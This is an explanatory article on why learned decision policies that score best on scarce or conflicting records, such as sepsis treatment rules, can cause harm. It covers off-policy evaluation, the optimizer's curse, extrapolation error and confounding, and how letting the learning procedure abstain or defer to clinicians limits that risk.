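# Why policies that look optimal on limited or conflicting data can cause harm, and how the option to abstain protects in high-risk use

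## What is a learned policy, and what does it mean to refuse one?

A policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker knows about a case to an action. A hospital's dosing table is a policy, and so is the software that turns a car's sensor readings into a braking command. People write many such rules by hand, but a computer finds a learned policy by searching past records for the rule with the best results. Researchers have proposed learned policies for intensive care, driving, robotics, advertising and the allocation of public money.

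When records are scarce or contradict each other, the policy that looks best on them can do worse than the practice it replaces. One safeguard is to let the learning procedure abstain, either by releasing no policy or by releasing one that leaves some cases to a doctor, a driver or a simpler control system.

### Two drugs and 200 patients

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors treat an infection with one of two drugs, usually A and occasionally B. The hospital has records of 200 past patients, half of them under 65, and knows who recovered within 30 days.

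| Patients | Drug | Treated | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | A | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Under 65 | B | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 65 and over | A | 90 | 54 | 60% |
| 65 and over | B | 10 | 5 | 50% |

If a policy can use only the age group, the hospital has four to choose from: A for everyone, B for everyone, B for younger and A for older patients, or the reverse. A policy's value is the average outcome it would produce in use, here the share of patients who would recover. From the records, we estimate a value of 65% for A for everyone, 65% for B for everyone, 70% for B for younger and A for older patients (half of 80% plus half of 60%), and 60% for the reverse. A learning algorithm compares these estimates and returns the policy with the highest value.

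The baseline is the existing practice that the new policy would replace. Under it, 131 of the 200 patients (65.5%) recovered. The fallback is whatever acts when the learned policy does not, which may be the baseline, a human or a simpler controller. In this hospital the fallback and the baseline are the same, because without a new policy the doctors keep prescribing as before.

Nobody has yet treated a patient under the new policy, so the 70% is an estimate. The policy's true value is the result it would produce if deployed. Estimating the value of one policy from records produced under another is called off-policy evaluation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) calls the new rule the target policy and the rule that generated the records the behaviour policy.

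A common method weights each record by the inverse of the probability that the patient would receive the drug they received. A younger patient had a one-in-five chance of getting B, so each recovery on B in that group counts five times, and 16 recoveries stand for 80 in 100. The weighting is necessary because each patient shows the outcome of only one drug, and how the same person would have done on the other is unknown. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty. How far an estimate can be trusted therefore depends on data support, which is how often the records contain the actions the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take them. Here the claimed improvement depends entirely on the 20 younger patients who received B, so one recovery more or fewer would change the figure for the younger group by five percentage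 points.

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best rule for adding vasopressin to the treatment of patients who were already receiving one drug to raise their blood pressure. The study used the records of 3,608 such patients. Each hour, the rule could recommend either starting vasopressin or not starting it. The study used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the rule that collects the most reward over a sequence of decisions. In records from other hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas clinicians had given it to 31%, so more than half of those patients never received a drug that the rule recommended for them.

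In off-policy evaluation, the rule had a higher estimated average reward than the clinicians' own decisions. But Kalimouttou and colleagues warn that the result is open to confounding, meaning that some unrecorded factor may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

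### What "optimal" refers to

The vasopressin study calls its result the optimal rule, which is standard usage. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes how such results are commonly produced. A designer picks a set of candidate solutions and an objective function *f*, and the algorithm looks for the candidate θ with the highest *f*(θ). Because the algorithm has no access to the true *f*(θ), it estimates the value from data and returns the candidate with the highest estimate. "Optimal" therefore means best on these data and for this objective, though both qualifications go unstated.

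Data can mislead simply because estimates are imprecise. Economists use the term empirical welfare maximisation for choosing the policy with the highest estimated welfare. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy may rank first because its estimate is noisy, while a close second with a much more precise estimate is better.

The damage can be worse when the data contain few examples of the actions a policy would take. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a paper on sepsis treatment, describes how a policy that never treats critically ill patients could still score very well. The evaluation weights each recorded patient by how closely the policy's actions match the care that patient received. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so those who died under treatment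 get weights near zero, and most of the deaths barely count towards the score.

Somebody also has to choose the objective. In the vasopressin study, the researchers used a reward that combined survival, blood lactate, blood pressure, an organ failure score and the dose of the first drug, with weights they had fixed in advance. Thomas and colleagues give an artificial example of how an innocent-looking objective can go wrong. They generated data on job applicants from two equally large groups, with aptitudes mostly between −3 and 3, and fitted the line that predicted aptitude from résumé quality with the smallest average squared error. On average, the line underrated one group by a third of a point and overrated the other by the same amount. The gap came from minimizing that error, since the data were neither biased nor unbalanced and the gap remained even with unlimited data.

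*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) separates the search for an optimal policy from the search for an improving one, which only has to beat giving everybody the same treatment. If the available drugs work equally well for some group of patients, no number of records can establish with confidence which is best for them. A policy can still improve on uniform treatment without settling that question, because the choice does not matter for those patients.

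### Why high-risk settings are different

An online shop that doubts an estimate can try the policy on some customers for a week. If sales fall, the shop restores the old rule, and the trial has still provided the missing data. High-risk settings rule out this approach because some errors can't be undone, such as a hospital death from a wrong dose, and because trying actions to learn from them may itself be unacceptable.

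The technical literature treats the risk of testing a policy live as the main reason to learn from old records. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) names clinical trials and autonomous driving as areas where testing a policy by using it can be costly, dangerous or unethical. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same grounds for offline reinforcement learning, which uses historical data without further contact with the environment. *DeepEN* (2025), a study of tube feeding in intensive care, rules out live exploration because the environment in healthcare consists of real patients. *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (2023) adds criminal justice to the fields where a new policy can do great harm and needs adequate evidence before it takes effect.

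Medicine does experiment on patients in randomised trials, but trials are slow and expensive, and their organisers need some reason beforehand to think that the new treatment is no worse than the old one. A new policy therefore has to be judged first from existing records. An inflated estimate costs the online shop a week's revenue, but in a hospital the estimate may be the only check on a bad policy before it is used on a patient.

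### Deploy, reject or refuse

A new policy can receive one of three verdicts, not just yes or no, and each is possible in the hospital example.

- **Deploy.** Suppose that the hospital had records of 10,000 younger patients. Of 8,000 on A, 5,600 recovered (70%), and of 2,000 on B, 1,600 recovered (80%). The rates are those of the table, but chance can no longer explain the difference. Unless doctors had been choosing B for the healthier patients, the hospital has good grounds to adopt the policy.
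- **Reject.** Suppose that only 1,000 of the 2,000 younger patients on B had recovered. The records now show, with the same proviso, that the policy would harm younger patients, and the hospital should drop it.
- **Refuse.** With 16 recoveries among 20 patients the hospital can say neither. If B were no better than A, with a true recovery rate of 70%, chance alone would still produce 16 or more recoveries in about 24% of such samples. Even with a true rate of 60%, clearly worse than A, it would do so in about 5%.

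Refusing a policy in this sense means deciding not to use it because the evidence does not show that it is safe enough. The policy may still be safe, and data from more patients might show that it is excellent. If an institution can only answer yes or no, it must treat undecided policies as one or the other. If it deploys every policy that nobody has shown to be harmful, it will deploy the one based on 20 patients.

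Bastani and colleagues define a similar distinction mathematically. Their algorithms may return a policy, "0" or "??". The "0" means that, at the chosen level of confidence, no improving policy exists, while "??" means that the data do not permit a confident answer. These two outputs roughly correspond to rejecting and refusing, except that "0" rules out every policy at once rather than a single one. They count an algorithm as valid if the probability that it returns a wrong answer, whether a policy or "0", is at most δ, a limit set by the user, such as 5%.

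The two negative verdicts also lead to different next steps. A rejected policy needs no more work. After a refusal, the hospital might collect more records, record more about each patient, run a randomised trial or give up on data-driven prescribing for this infection. Bastani and colleagues list these options and prove that data can sometimes show that an improving policy exists before there are enough data to identify it. This happens when there are many types of patient and few records of each. The pooled records show that some types respond differently from the rest, but not reliably which ones. A hospital in that position would have a good reason to pay for a trial.

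### A whole policy or a single case

Refusal to deploy applies to an entire policy before it is used. Case-level abstention happens during use, when a deployed policy leaves a single case to the fallback. Suppose the hospital has adopted a policy based on 10,000 records, and a patient arrives with a rare kidney disease that hardly appears in them. The policy can return "ask the doctor" for this patient and keep prescribing for everyone else.

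In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Sawarni and colleagues object that existing methods for learning policies force a decision even when the prediction is uncertain. In their framework, a policy can choose to treat a patient, not treat, or output a star, which hands the decision to a safe default or an expert. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes an intermediate design that starts from the baseline and departs from it only in situations where the records hold enough data.

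A hospital needs both the option to refuse a whole policy and the option to abstain on individual patients. If its doctors had systematically given B to healthier patients, the records would make B look better than it is in every case, common or rare. A policy that abstained only on unusual patients would repeat that error for all the usual ones, so the hospital would need to refuse the policy itself. But if the hospital could only accept or refuse whole policies, it would have to give up a good rule for thousands of patients because of a few unusual cases.

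### Why "no policy" has to be a possible answer

An algorithm that must return a policy will return one whatever the data. In the hospital example, one of the four policies has the highest estimate, or ties for it, whether there are 10,000 records, 200 or eight. This would be true even if someone had filled in the table at random. Each time, the output is a rule with a favourable number attached, and the user cannot tell from the rule whether the data justified it. The algorithm therefore needs a way to return no policy. Thomas and colleagues propose this option and call it No Solution Found.

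They also tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal and too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm changed the treatment in every trial and often made low blood sugar more common, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. Their algorithm, which could leave the existing treatment in place, never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials, and it still found safe improvements with three to six months of data. The inventors of the method ran these trials in simulation, so the results illustrate the argument more than they prove it.

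A procedure that scores policies more carefully still needs the option to refuse. Chernozhukov and colleagues subtract from each policy's estimate a penalty that grows with its imprecision, then choose the policy with the highest result. Their rule is much less likely to choose a policy because of a lucky result from 20 patients, but if every candidate is bad, it still chooses a bad one. The hospital can solve this by adding its existing practice to the candidates, which in effect allows the procedure to refuse.

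A system that is allowed to refuse can also refuse too often. An algorithm that always returns No Solution Found never releases a harmful policy, as Thomas and colleagues concede, but it is useless. Any claim of safety therefore needs to include the decision rate, which is the share of cases or candidate policies on which the system does not abstain.

The argument for abstaining depends above all on an acceptable fallback. Thomas and colleagues say that their approach suits problems where an existing mechanism already makes the decisions and can continue to do so, but that it may not be viable where the algorithm must supply a decision. Theorists make different assumptions about the fallback. Bastani and colleagues assume that a patient on whom the policy abstains receives a fixed baseline treatment. Sawarni and colleagues credit each abstention with the result of a coin toss between the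 two treatments, plus a small bonus. For the older patients in the table, a coin toss would give a recovery rate of 55%, and the doctors achieved 59%, so a modest bonus would be realistic. In a hospital whose doctors did worse than a coin toss, the same assumption would make abstention look safer than it is. A car at motorway speed can't be left as it is, because it needs some steering and braking command at every moment, even when the learned policy abstains.

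## Why does the best-scoring policy on scarce data often disappoint?

When a learning algorithm ranks policies by their results on past records, it tends to overestimate how well the top policy will perform. This is partly due to luck, which matters most when each score comes from few patients. It is also partly due to actions that doctors rarely or never took, because the records then contain little evidence against a favourable guess. Policies that make many decisions in a row are even harder to evaluate, because very few past patients received the whole sequence that such a policy would have chosen.

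### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Suppose a hospital compares 20 policies, and 70% of patients would recover under each. It tests each policy on a different group of 50 patients and scores it by the share who recover. Each score will differ from 70% by chance, typically by about 6.5 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50)). The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the winning policy scores about 82%, although only 70% of patients will recover when the hospital uses it.

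All 20 candidates are equally good, so the hospital risks harm only if they are worse than its existing practice. If 75% of patients recover under existing practice, every candidate is worse. Yet in more than 99% of such contests, at least one of the 20 will score above 75%, and a hospital that takes that score at face value will replace a better treatment with a worse one.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it arises even if each estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winning policy has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best policy. The estimate for the truly best policy is correct on average, and that policy's true value is at least as high as the winner's. On average, therefore, the winner's estimate is at least as high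 as its true value, and with noisy scores it is usually higher.

The excess grows with the number of candidates. If all are equally good, it averages 0.56 standard errors with two candidates, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the candidates really differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's figure from 0.22 to 0.54 standard errors. The truly best of these three scores highest only 73% of the time. Scoring all candidates on the same patients usually helps, because much of the luck then affects them all equally and doesn't change which one scores highest.

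A single learned policy can involve many small comparisons of this kind. Suppose the hospital divides 200 patients into ten groups, with ten patients on each of two drugs in every group, and both drugs have a true recovery rate of 70% in every group. The algorithm picks the better-looking drug in each group, and that drug's observed recovery rate is on average about eight points too high. Averaging over the ten groups doesn't remove this error, because the expected error is upward in every group. The resulting policy has an estimated value of about 78%, although it is no better than choosing each patient's drug by coin toss. The more finely a policy tailors treatment, the fewer patients inform each choice and the larger the overestimate becomes.

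Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls noisy estimates more strongly. Someone who knew that the 20 policies hardly differed would move the 82% almost all the way back to 70%. Ben-Haim objects that the correction needs probability distributions that somebody must supply. The scores can provide some of this information. If the 20 scores vary no more than they would by luck, that suggests the policies are about equally good. With only two or three policies, one can learn little from the spread of scores.

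### Actions that the records barely contain

Luck matters less as records accumulate. With 5,000 patients per policy instead of 50, the standard error falls to 0.65 points and the winner scores about 71%. But if a policy recommends an action that no doctor has ever taken, more records of the same practice provide no evidence about that action.

Suppose 60% of patients recover on 10 mg of a drug and 70% on 20 mg, and nobody has received more. A straight line through these two points predicts that everyone will recover on 50 mg. An algorithm that searches for the dose with the highest predicted recovery will choose 50 mg, even though the data don't rule out that this dose is lethal.

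Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this problem extrapolation error and explain how reinforcement learning makes it worse. Many such algorithms estimate a quantity *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. They adjust this estimate towards a target calculated from each recorded step:

target = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

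Here *r* is the reward received, *s*′ is the situation that followed, and γ is a discount factor, a number below one that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is taken over every action *a*′ available in the new situation, including those that nobody took there. If the estimate for such an action is too high, it becomes the maximum, and the error enters the estimate for the step before and then spreads to earlier steps. An estimate that is too low is ignored, so errors that were as likely to be too low as too high turn into overestimates.

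A system that collects its own data corrects an overestimate when it tries the overrated action and gets a poor result. A system that learns only from fixed records can't try the action, so the overestimate remains.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated one-legged robot, using a standard algorithm and three sets of about a million recorded steps. In one test, two copies of the algorithm learned from the same data as it came in, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert controller. The algorithm soon moved away from the expert's actions towards ones it overrated, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar pattern on Atari video games, where existing algorithms trained on fixed data did worse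 than the policy that produced the data.

Most of these algorithms were developed for systems that could keep gathering experience, so their failure doesn't mean that all learning from records fails. The best results in the Atari study came from a version of Fujimoto and colleagues' own remedy, which considers only actions similar to those in the data. Another option is to show users where the data has gaps. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) mark treatments that never appear in the data for a given kind of patient.

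### Few patients match a long treatment plan

Even when doctors have taken each action often enough, they may rarely have taken the actions in the order a new policy requires. With the weighting method from the two-drug example, the evidence for such a policy runs out quickly.

For a treatment with several steps, the method has to compare how likely a patient's whole history is under the new policy and under the doctors. The probability of a history is a product of two kinds of factor: the chance that the decision-maker picks each action, and the chance that the patient's body responds as it did. The responses follow the same biology whoever decides, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. What remains is the importance weight of the history:

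*w* = [π_new(*a*₁|*s*₁) / π_old(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × … × [π_new(*a*_T|*s*_T) / π_old(*a*_T|*s*_T)]

Each fraction divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the doctors' probability of taking it. To estimate the new policy's value, an analyst multiplies each patient's outcome by *w* and averages over all patients. The result is right on average because the weights make each patient history count as often as it would occur under the new policy. This holds only if doctors sometimes took every action the new policy would take, and the analyst can estimate how often they did.

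Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that a patient can drop out of the calculation when the new policy is fixed, meaning that it always recommends one particular action in a given situation. A single disagreement between doctor and policy makes one fraction zero and therefore the whole weight zero, however closely the rest of the treatment agreed with the policy.

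Suppose that treatment takes ten steps and that at each step the doctor's choice matches the policy's with probability one half. The chance of matching at all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 17,000 patients, about 17 would match throughout, and each is weighted to represent 1,024. One death more or fewer among them changes the estimated survival rate by about six percentage points. The estimate can even exceed 100%. If 20 patients happen to match and all survive, the formula gives a survival rate of 20 × 1,024 / 17,000, or 120%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients prevents this but introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on only the few patients who matched.

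Analysts summarise this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size is 17,000 if all 17,000 patients have equal weight, but only 17 if 17 patients have equal weight and the rest have none. Unequal weights among those 17 reduce it further. If one patient has ten times the weight of each of the others, because the doctors' choices for that patient were unusual, the effective sample size falls to about six. A study that reports only the number of patients in its database can therefore make its evidence look stronger than it is.

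The further the policy departs from practice, the faster the evidence disappears. If doctors match the policy nine times out of ten, about 5,900 of the 17,000 patients match it at all ten steps. If doctors match it half the time over 20 steps, the expected number of patients who match throughout is far below one.

### What a held-out test can check

Machine learning researchers routinely guard against inflated scores by setting some records aside, learning from the rest and then testing the result on the records they set aside. This works well against the optimiser's curse. If the hospital scores its winning policy on 50 new patients, the new score will average 70%, because the luck that made the policy win doesn't carry over. The score can still easily be six or seven points off. And if the hospital tests all 20 policies on the new patients and again picks the best, the winner's score will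 again tend to be too high.

Testing on held-out patients helps much less with missing actions. These patients come from the same wards and doctors as the others, so if nobody received 50 mg, no held-out patient's outcome could show that the dose is dangerous. Any confounding in the original records is also in the held-out ones. For long treatments, setting patients aside makes matters worse because it leaves too few to test the policy on. A fifth of 17,000 patients is 3,400, of whom about three would match the policy at all ten steps.

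Gottesman and colleagues tried the procedure on records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They split the patients at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and estimating its value on the other 20%. The value had to lie between −100 and +100, but the simplest weighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. Estimates from a statistical model of the patients were much steadier but far too optimistic. Some implied that no patient would die, although 21% of the patients in the records had died. More refined weighting gave believable figures, but the estimates for the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment were too close and too uncertain for the researchers to conclude firmly which was best.

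### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

If optimism about rare actions causes much of the trouble, an algorithm can counter it with pessimism. Before choosing an action, pessimistic offline learning lowers the estimate for each one, subtracting more when there are fewer records of that action. Chernozhukov and colleagues' rule does the same for whole policies.

To see the effect in the two-drug hospital, suppose that two younger patients had also received a third drug, C, and both recovered. The penalty in this table is 100/√*n* percentage points, where *n* is the number of patients on the drug.

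| Drug | Patients | Recovery rate | Penalty | After penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70% | 11 | 59 |
| B | 20 | 80% | 22 | 58 |
| C | 2 | 100% | 71 | 29 |

Without a penalty, the algorithm would choose C based on two patients. With the penalty, A, which the doctors already use, narrowly scores highest. If the penalty were half as large, B would score highest, with 69 points against 65 for C and 64 for A. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much evidence the algorithm needs to depart from current practice.

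Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a guarantee for rules that choose the action with the highest estimated value minus a penalty. It requires that, with high probability, every estimate's error is no larger than its penalty. When this holds for a single decision, the chosen action's true value is at least its estimate minus its penalty. Because the rule chose the highest such difference, that value is also at least the best action's estimate minus its penalty. The best action's estimate can be too low by at most its penalty, so the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most twice the best action's penalty.

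Over a sequence of decisions, the bound adds up penalties only along the path that the optimal policy would follow. An inferior treatment with two lucky recoveries no longer does damage, however poorly the records cover it, and the algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which policy is optimal. But if the records hardly cover the best policy either, the bound is so wide that it guarantees almost nothing. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of results from 2018 to 2025, Steier (2025) adds that when the data don't cover the target policy at all, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions. He advises checking coverage before trying to improve a policy and, if coverage is poor, delaying deployment until more data are available.

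The proof also assumes that what happened after each recorded step depended only on the recorded situation and action, and that the same rules will apply in use. This can hold however doctors used the recorded information to choose treatments. But if they also reacted to something that nobody wrote down, or if the hospital's patients have changed since the data were collected, the assumption fails, and a large penalty for small numbers of records doesn't fix it.

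A penalty that depends only on the number of records can be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews methods that also account for how much the outcomes vary. If nearly everyone responds to a drug the same way, fewer patients are needed to establish its effect. It is harder to know whether any penalty is large enough for complex models. Steier warns that applying guarantees for simple linear models to the features of a deep neural network can create false confidence.

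### Departing from practice only where the records are dense

Penalties can also rule out good treatments. Suppose 500 patients received a drug and nearly all did well, but they then passed through hundreds of different conditions, each rare in the records. An algorithm that penalizes every rare condition may reject the drug despite the good outcomes. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2025) presents an artificial example of this kind and proposes an algorithm, Decision Points RL, that avoids the problem.

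The algorithm counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. It keeps an action only if the count reaches a threshold *N* and patients who received it did at least as well, on average, as all patients in that situation. Situations with at least one such action become decision points, where the policy may recommend a change. In all other situations, the policy returns "DEFER" and leaves the decision to the clinician. The 500 patients would be enough to make the drug eligible, because the algorithm uses their final outcomes and doesn't need many records at every later step. For continuous measurements such as blood pressure, a version of the algorithm counts patients with similar values.

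Sharma and colleagues tested this version on records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using a threshold of 50. It deferred more than 95% of the time and was the only method tested whose estimated value exceeded that of the clinicians' own decisions. That estimate comes from off-policy evaluation and has not been confirmed by treating patients. However, a policy that rarely departs from practice is much easier to evaluate. In the example of 17,000 patients and ten steps, suppose a policy deferred at a random 95% of steps and doctors matched its recommendation half the time at the others. The effective sample size would be about 10,400 instead of 17.

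The algorithm also comes with a guarantee. For a finite number of situations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by no more than

[*V*_max / (1 − γ)] × √[ln(*C*/δ) / *N*]

where *V*_max is the highest possible value and *C* is the number of situation and action pairs that reach the threshold. Earlier bounds grew with the number of all possible pairs, which in medicine can be enormous, so this is a real improvement. At realistic sample sizes it may still be empty. With *N* = 50, γ = 0.9, δ = 5% and only one eligible pair, the permitted loss is about 2.4 times *V*_max, more than any policy could lose. The version for continuous measurements has the same problem at these settings. To limit the loss to a tenth of *V*_max with 100 eligible pairs, the hospital would need about 76,000 records of each.

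*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that several provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their guarantees become useful. Scholl and colleagues also examined Soft-SPIBB, a family of algorithms that limits departures from the baseline according to how uncertain each action is. They showed that its inventors' published proof of safety depends on an assumption that is false in some cases, and they had to change the algorithm to obtain a valid proof.

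## What goes wrong when the data contradict each other?

A penalty for rarely tried actions shrinks as records accumulate, so a procedure that relies on it becomes more confident with every new patient. That confidence is misplaced if the records conflict and the procedure averages over the conflict. Four kinds of conflict matter here:

- Similar cases have different recorded actions or labels. Two drivers avoid the same obstacle on different sides, or two reviewers disagree about when an illness began.
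- A treatment helps at one hospital, or in one decade, and harms in another.
- Records of ordinary practice suggest a benefit, and a randomised trial finds harm.
- A treatment improves one outcome and worsens another, for instance by saving lives but leaving more survivors disabled.

### Averaging two good answers

Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of human drivers who meet an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of them steer 20 degrees to the left, half steer 20 degrees to the right, and all pass safely. Many algorithms look for the angle with the smallest average squared difference from the recorded ones. If *a* is the chosen angle, with left as negative, that average is

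½(*a* + 20)² + ½(*a* − 20)² = *a*² + 400

The average squared error is smallest at *a* = 0, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. Steering left, as half of the drivers did, is safe but gives an error of 800 instead of 400. If 60% of the drivers had gone left, the angle with the smallest error would be four degrees to the left, and the car would probably still crash. More recordings would only make the estimate of that angle more precise, and the angle would also have the smallest squared error in a held-out test.

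Every recorded action in this example is correct, so the algorithm can avoid the problem by treating left and right as separate options, picking one, and sticking to it. A controller that chose again several times a second could swerve back and forth until it hit the obstacle.

Conflicting labels are harder to deal with, because at most one of them can be right. US hospitals have to report whether they gave sepsis patients certain treatments within fixed time limits, so a reviewer must decide when the sepsis began. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study at three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on that time in only 36% of cases. If one reviewer puts the start at 2 p.m. and another at 8 p.m., a model that averages their labels learns 5 p.m., a time neither reviewer would accept.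 A clearer definition of when sepsis begins would help such a model more than more labels of the same quality.

### A gain at one hospital, a loss at another

Suppose two hospitals pool their records of a treatment, and we know its effect at each of them exactly.

| Hospital | Patients | Success without treatment | Success with treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
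| B | 100 | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Pooled | 500 | 56% | 60% | +4 points |

Treating everyone produces 40 more successes at A and 20 fewer at B, a net gain of 20 among 500 patients. A procedure that uses only the pooled figures will therefore treat everyone and harm the patients at B. If it could take the hospital into account, it would treat only at A and raise the overall success rate by eight percentage points instead of four. The pooled result also depends on how many records each hospital contributes. If B supplied more than a third of the patients, the pooled effect would be negative, and the same procedure would withhold a useful treatment at A.

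Studies of sepsis care have produced conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial in Africa in which giving patients large amounts of fluid was associated with worse breathing and more deaths. Trials in wealthier hospitals found no difference in mortality between generous and restrictive fluid use. But those trials generally enrolled patients who had already received a substantial first dose, so part of the apparent contradiction may be due to the trials testing different things. Conclusions also change over time. Early guidelines recommended strict targets for blood pressure and circulation, but later trials in less severely ill patients found these targets no better than usual care at the time.

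One response is to judge a policy by its result at the hospital where it does worst. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for treatments with several steps. Its algorithm describes patients at every hospital with the same features and estimates, separately for each hospital, how much each feature contributes to present and future rewards. It then keeps the lowest estimate for each feature across hospitals and subtracts a penalty where data are scarce. In theory, the policy will do at least as well as the resulting worst-case value at every participating hospital.

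One drawback of this protection is that the lowest estimates may come from different hospitals, so the policy guards against a composite hospital that may not exist. Another is that the hospital with the fewest records determines how large the error can be. Xu and colleagues therefore allow similar hospitals to pool their records, which reduces sampling error but introduces a new error to the extent that the hospitals differ. Off-policy evaluation on held-out records of multiple sclerosis treatment suggested that their policy did better at its worst source than the alternatives did at theirs.

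Guaranteeing a minimum success rate at every hospital can still leave some hospitals worse off than before. In the table, treating everyone gives 60% success at both hospitals, while treating nobody gives 50% at A and 80% at B. A procedure that maximises the lowest success rate would treat everyone, even though success at B would fall by 20 points. To protect patients at B, the procedure has to compare each hospital with its own baseline. A rule that can't tell the hospitals apart would then have to treat nobody, and patients at A would miss out on a 10-point improvement.

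### Doctors know more than they record

Suppose a database contains 200 patients whose recorded measurements are alike, but half of them are much sicker than the rest. Their doctors can see this at the bedside but don't write it down.

| Patients | Drug | Number | Survived | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Severe | No | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Mild | Yes | 10 | 9 | 90% |
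| Mild | No | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| All, as recorded | Yes | 90 | 57 | 63% |
| All, as recorded | No | 110 | 91 | 83% |

The drug raises survival by 10 points in severe cases and makes no difference in mild ones, so giving it to everyone instead of nobody would raise overall survival from 70% to 75%. But an analyst who sees only the last two rows finds that survival is 19 points lower among patients who got the drug, because doctors mostly gave it to the sicker patients.

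Adding more patients of the same kind makes this worse. With 200 records, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −32 to −7 points. With 20,000 records in the same proportions, it runs from −21 to −18. The true effect of +5 lies outside both intervals, but the narrower one looks far more trustworthy.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their work on sepsis. Their method sorts patients into groups with similar measurements and learns one recommendation for each group. When patients in a group respond differently, the policy tends to recommend too little treatment, because healthier patients usually receive less treatment and still do better. They reduced the problem by forming groups from the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Within the new groups, doctors had given more similar drug doses to patients with and without septic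 shock. However, shock could be identified from the records, so this comparison can't test whether doctors also reacted to something the records lack.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that tried to cut costs by identifying pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home. A program that searched the records for simple rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, even though doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

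The rule correctly described patients who received that care, but it would have been dangerous as a policy, because sending asthma patients home as "low risk" would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. The records included asthma, but the model didn't account for the treatment that asthma led to.

The intensive-care explanation is an interpretation that the project's doctors considered probable, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account published by the American scientific society AAAS. The doctors added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

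The project's researchers knew that their data had a more general gap, because every patient had been in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, worked with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and tested their rules on 4,352 patients whose records they had set aside. One set of rules classed about a third of the test patients as low risk, and only 1% of this group died, which met the standard that the project's doctors had set. But the researchers warned that using such a model to send patients home assumes that they would be no more likely to die there than in hospital, and they planned to check this on data that included outpatients.

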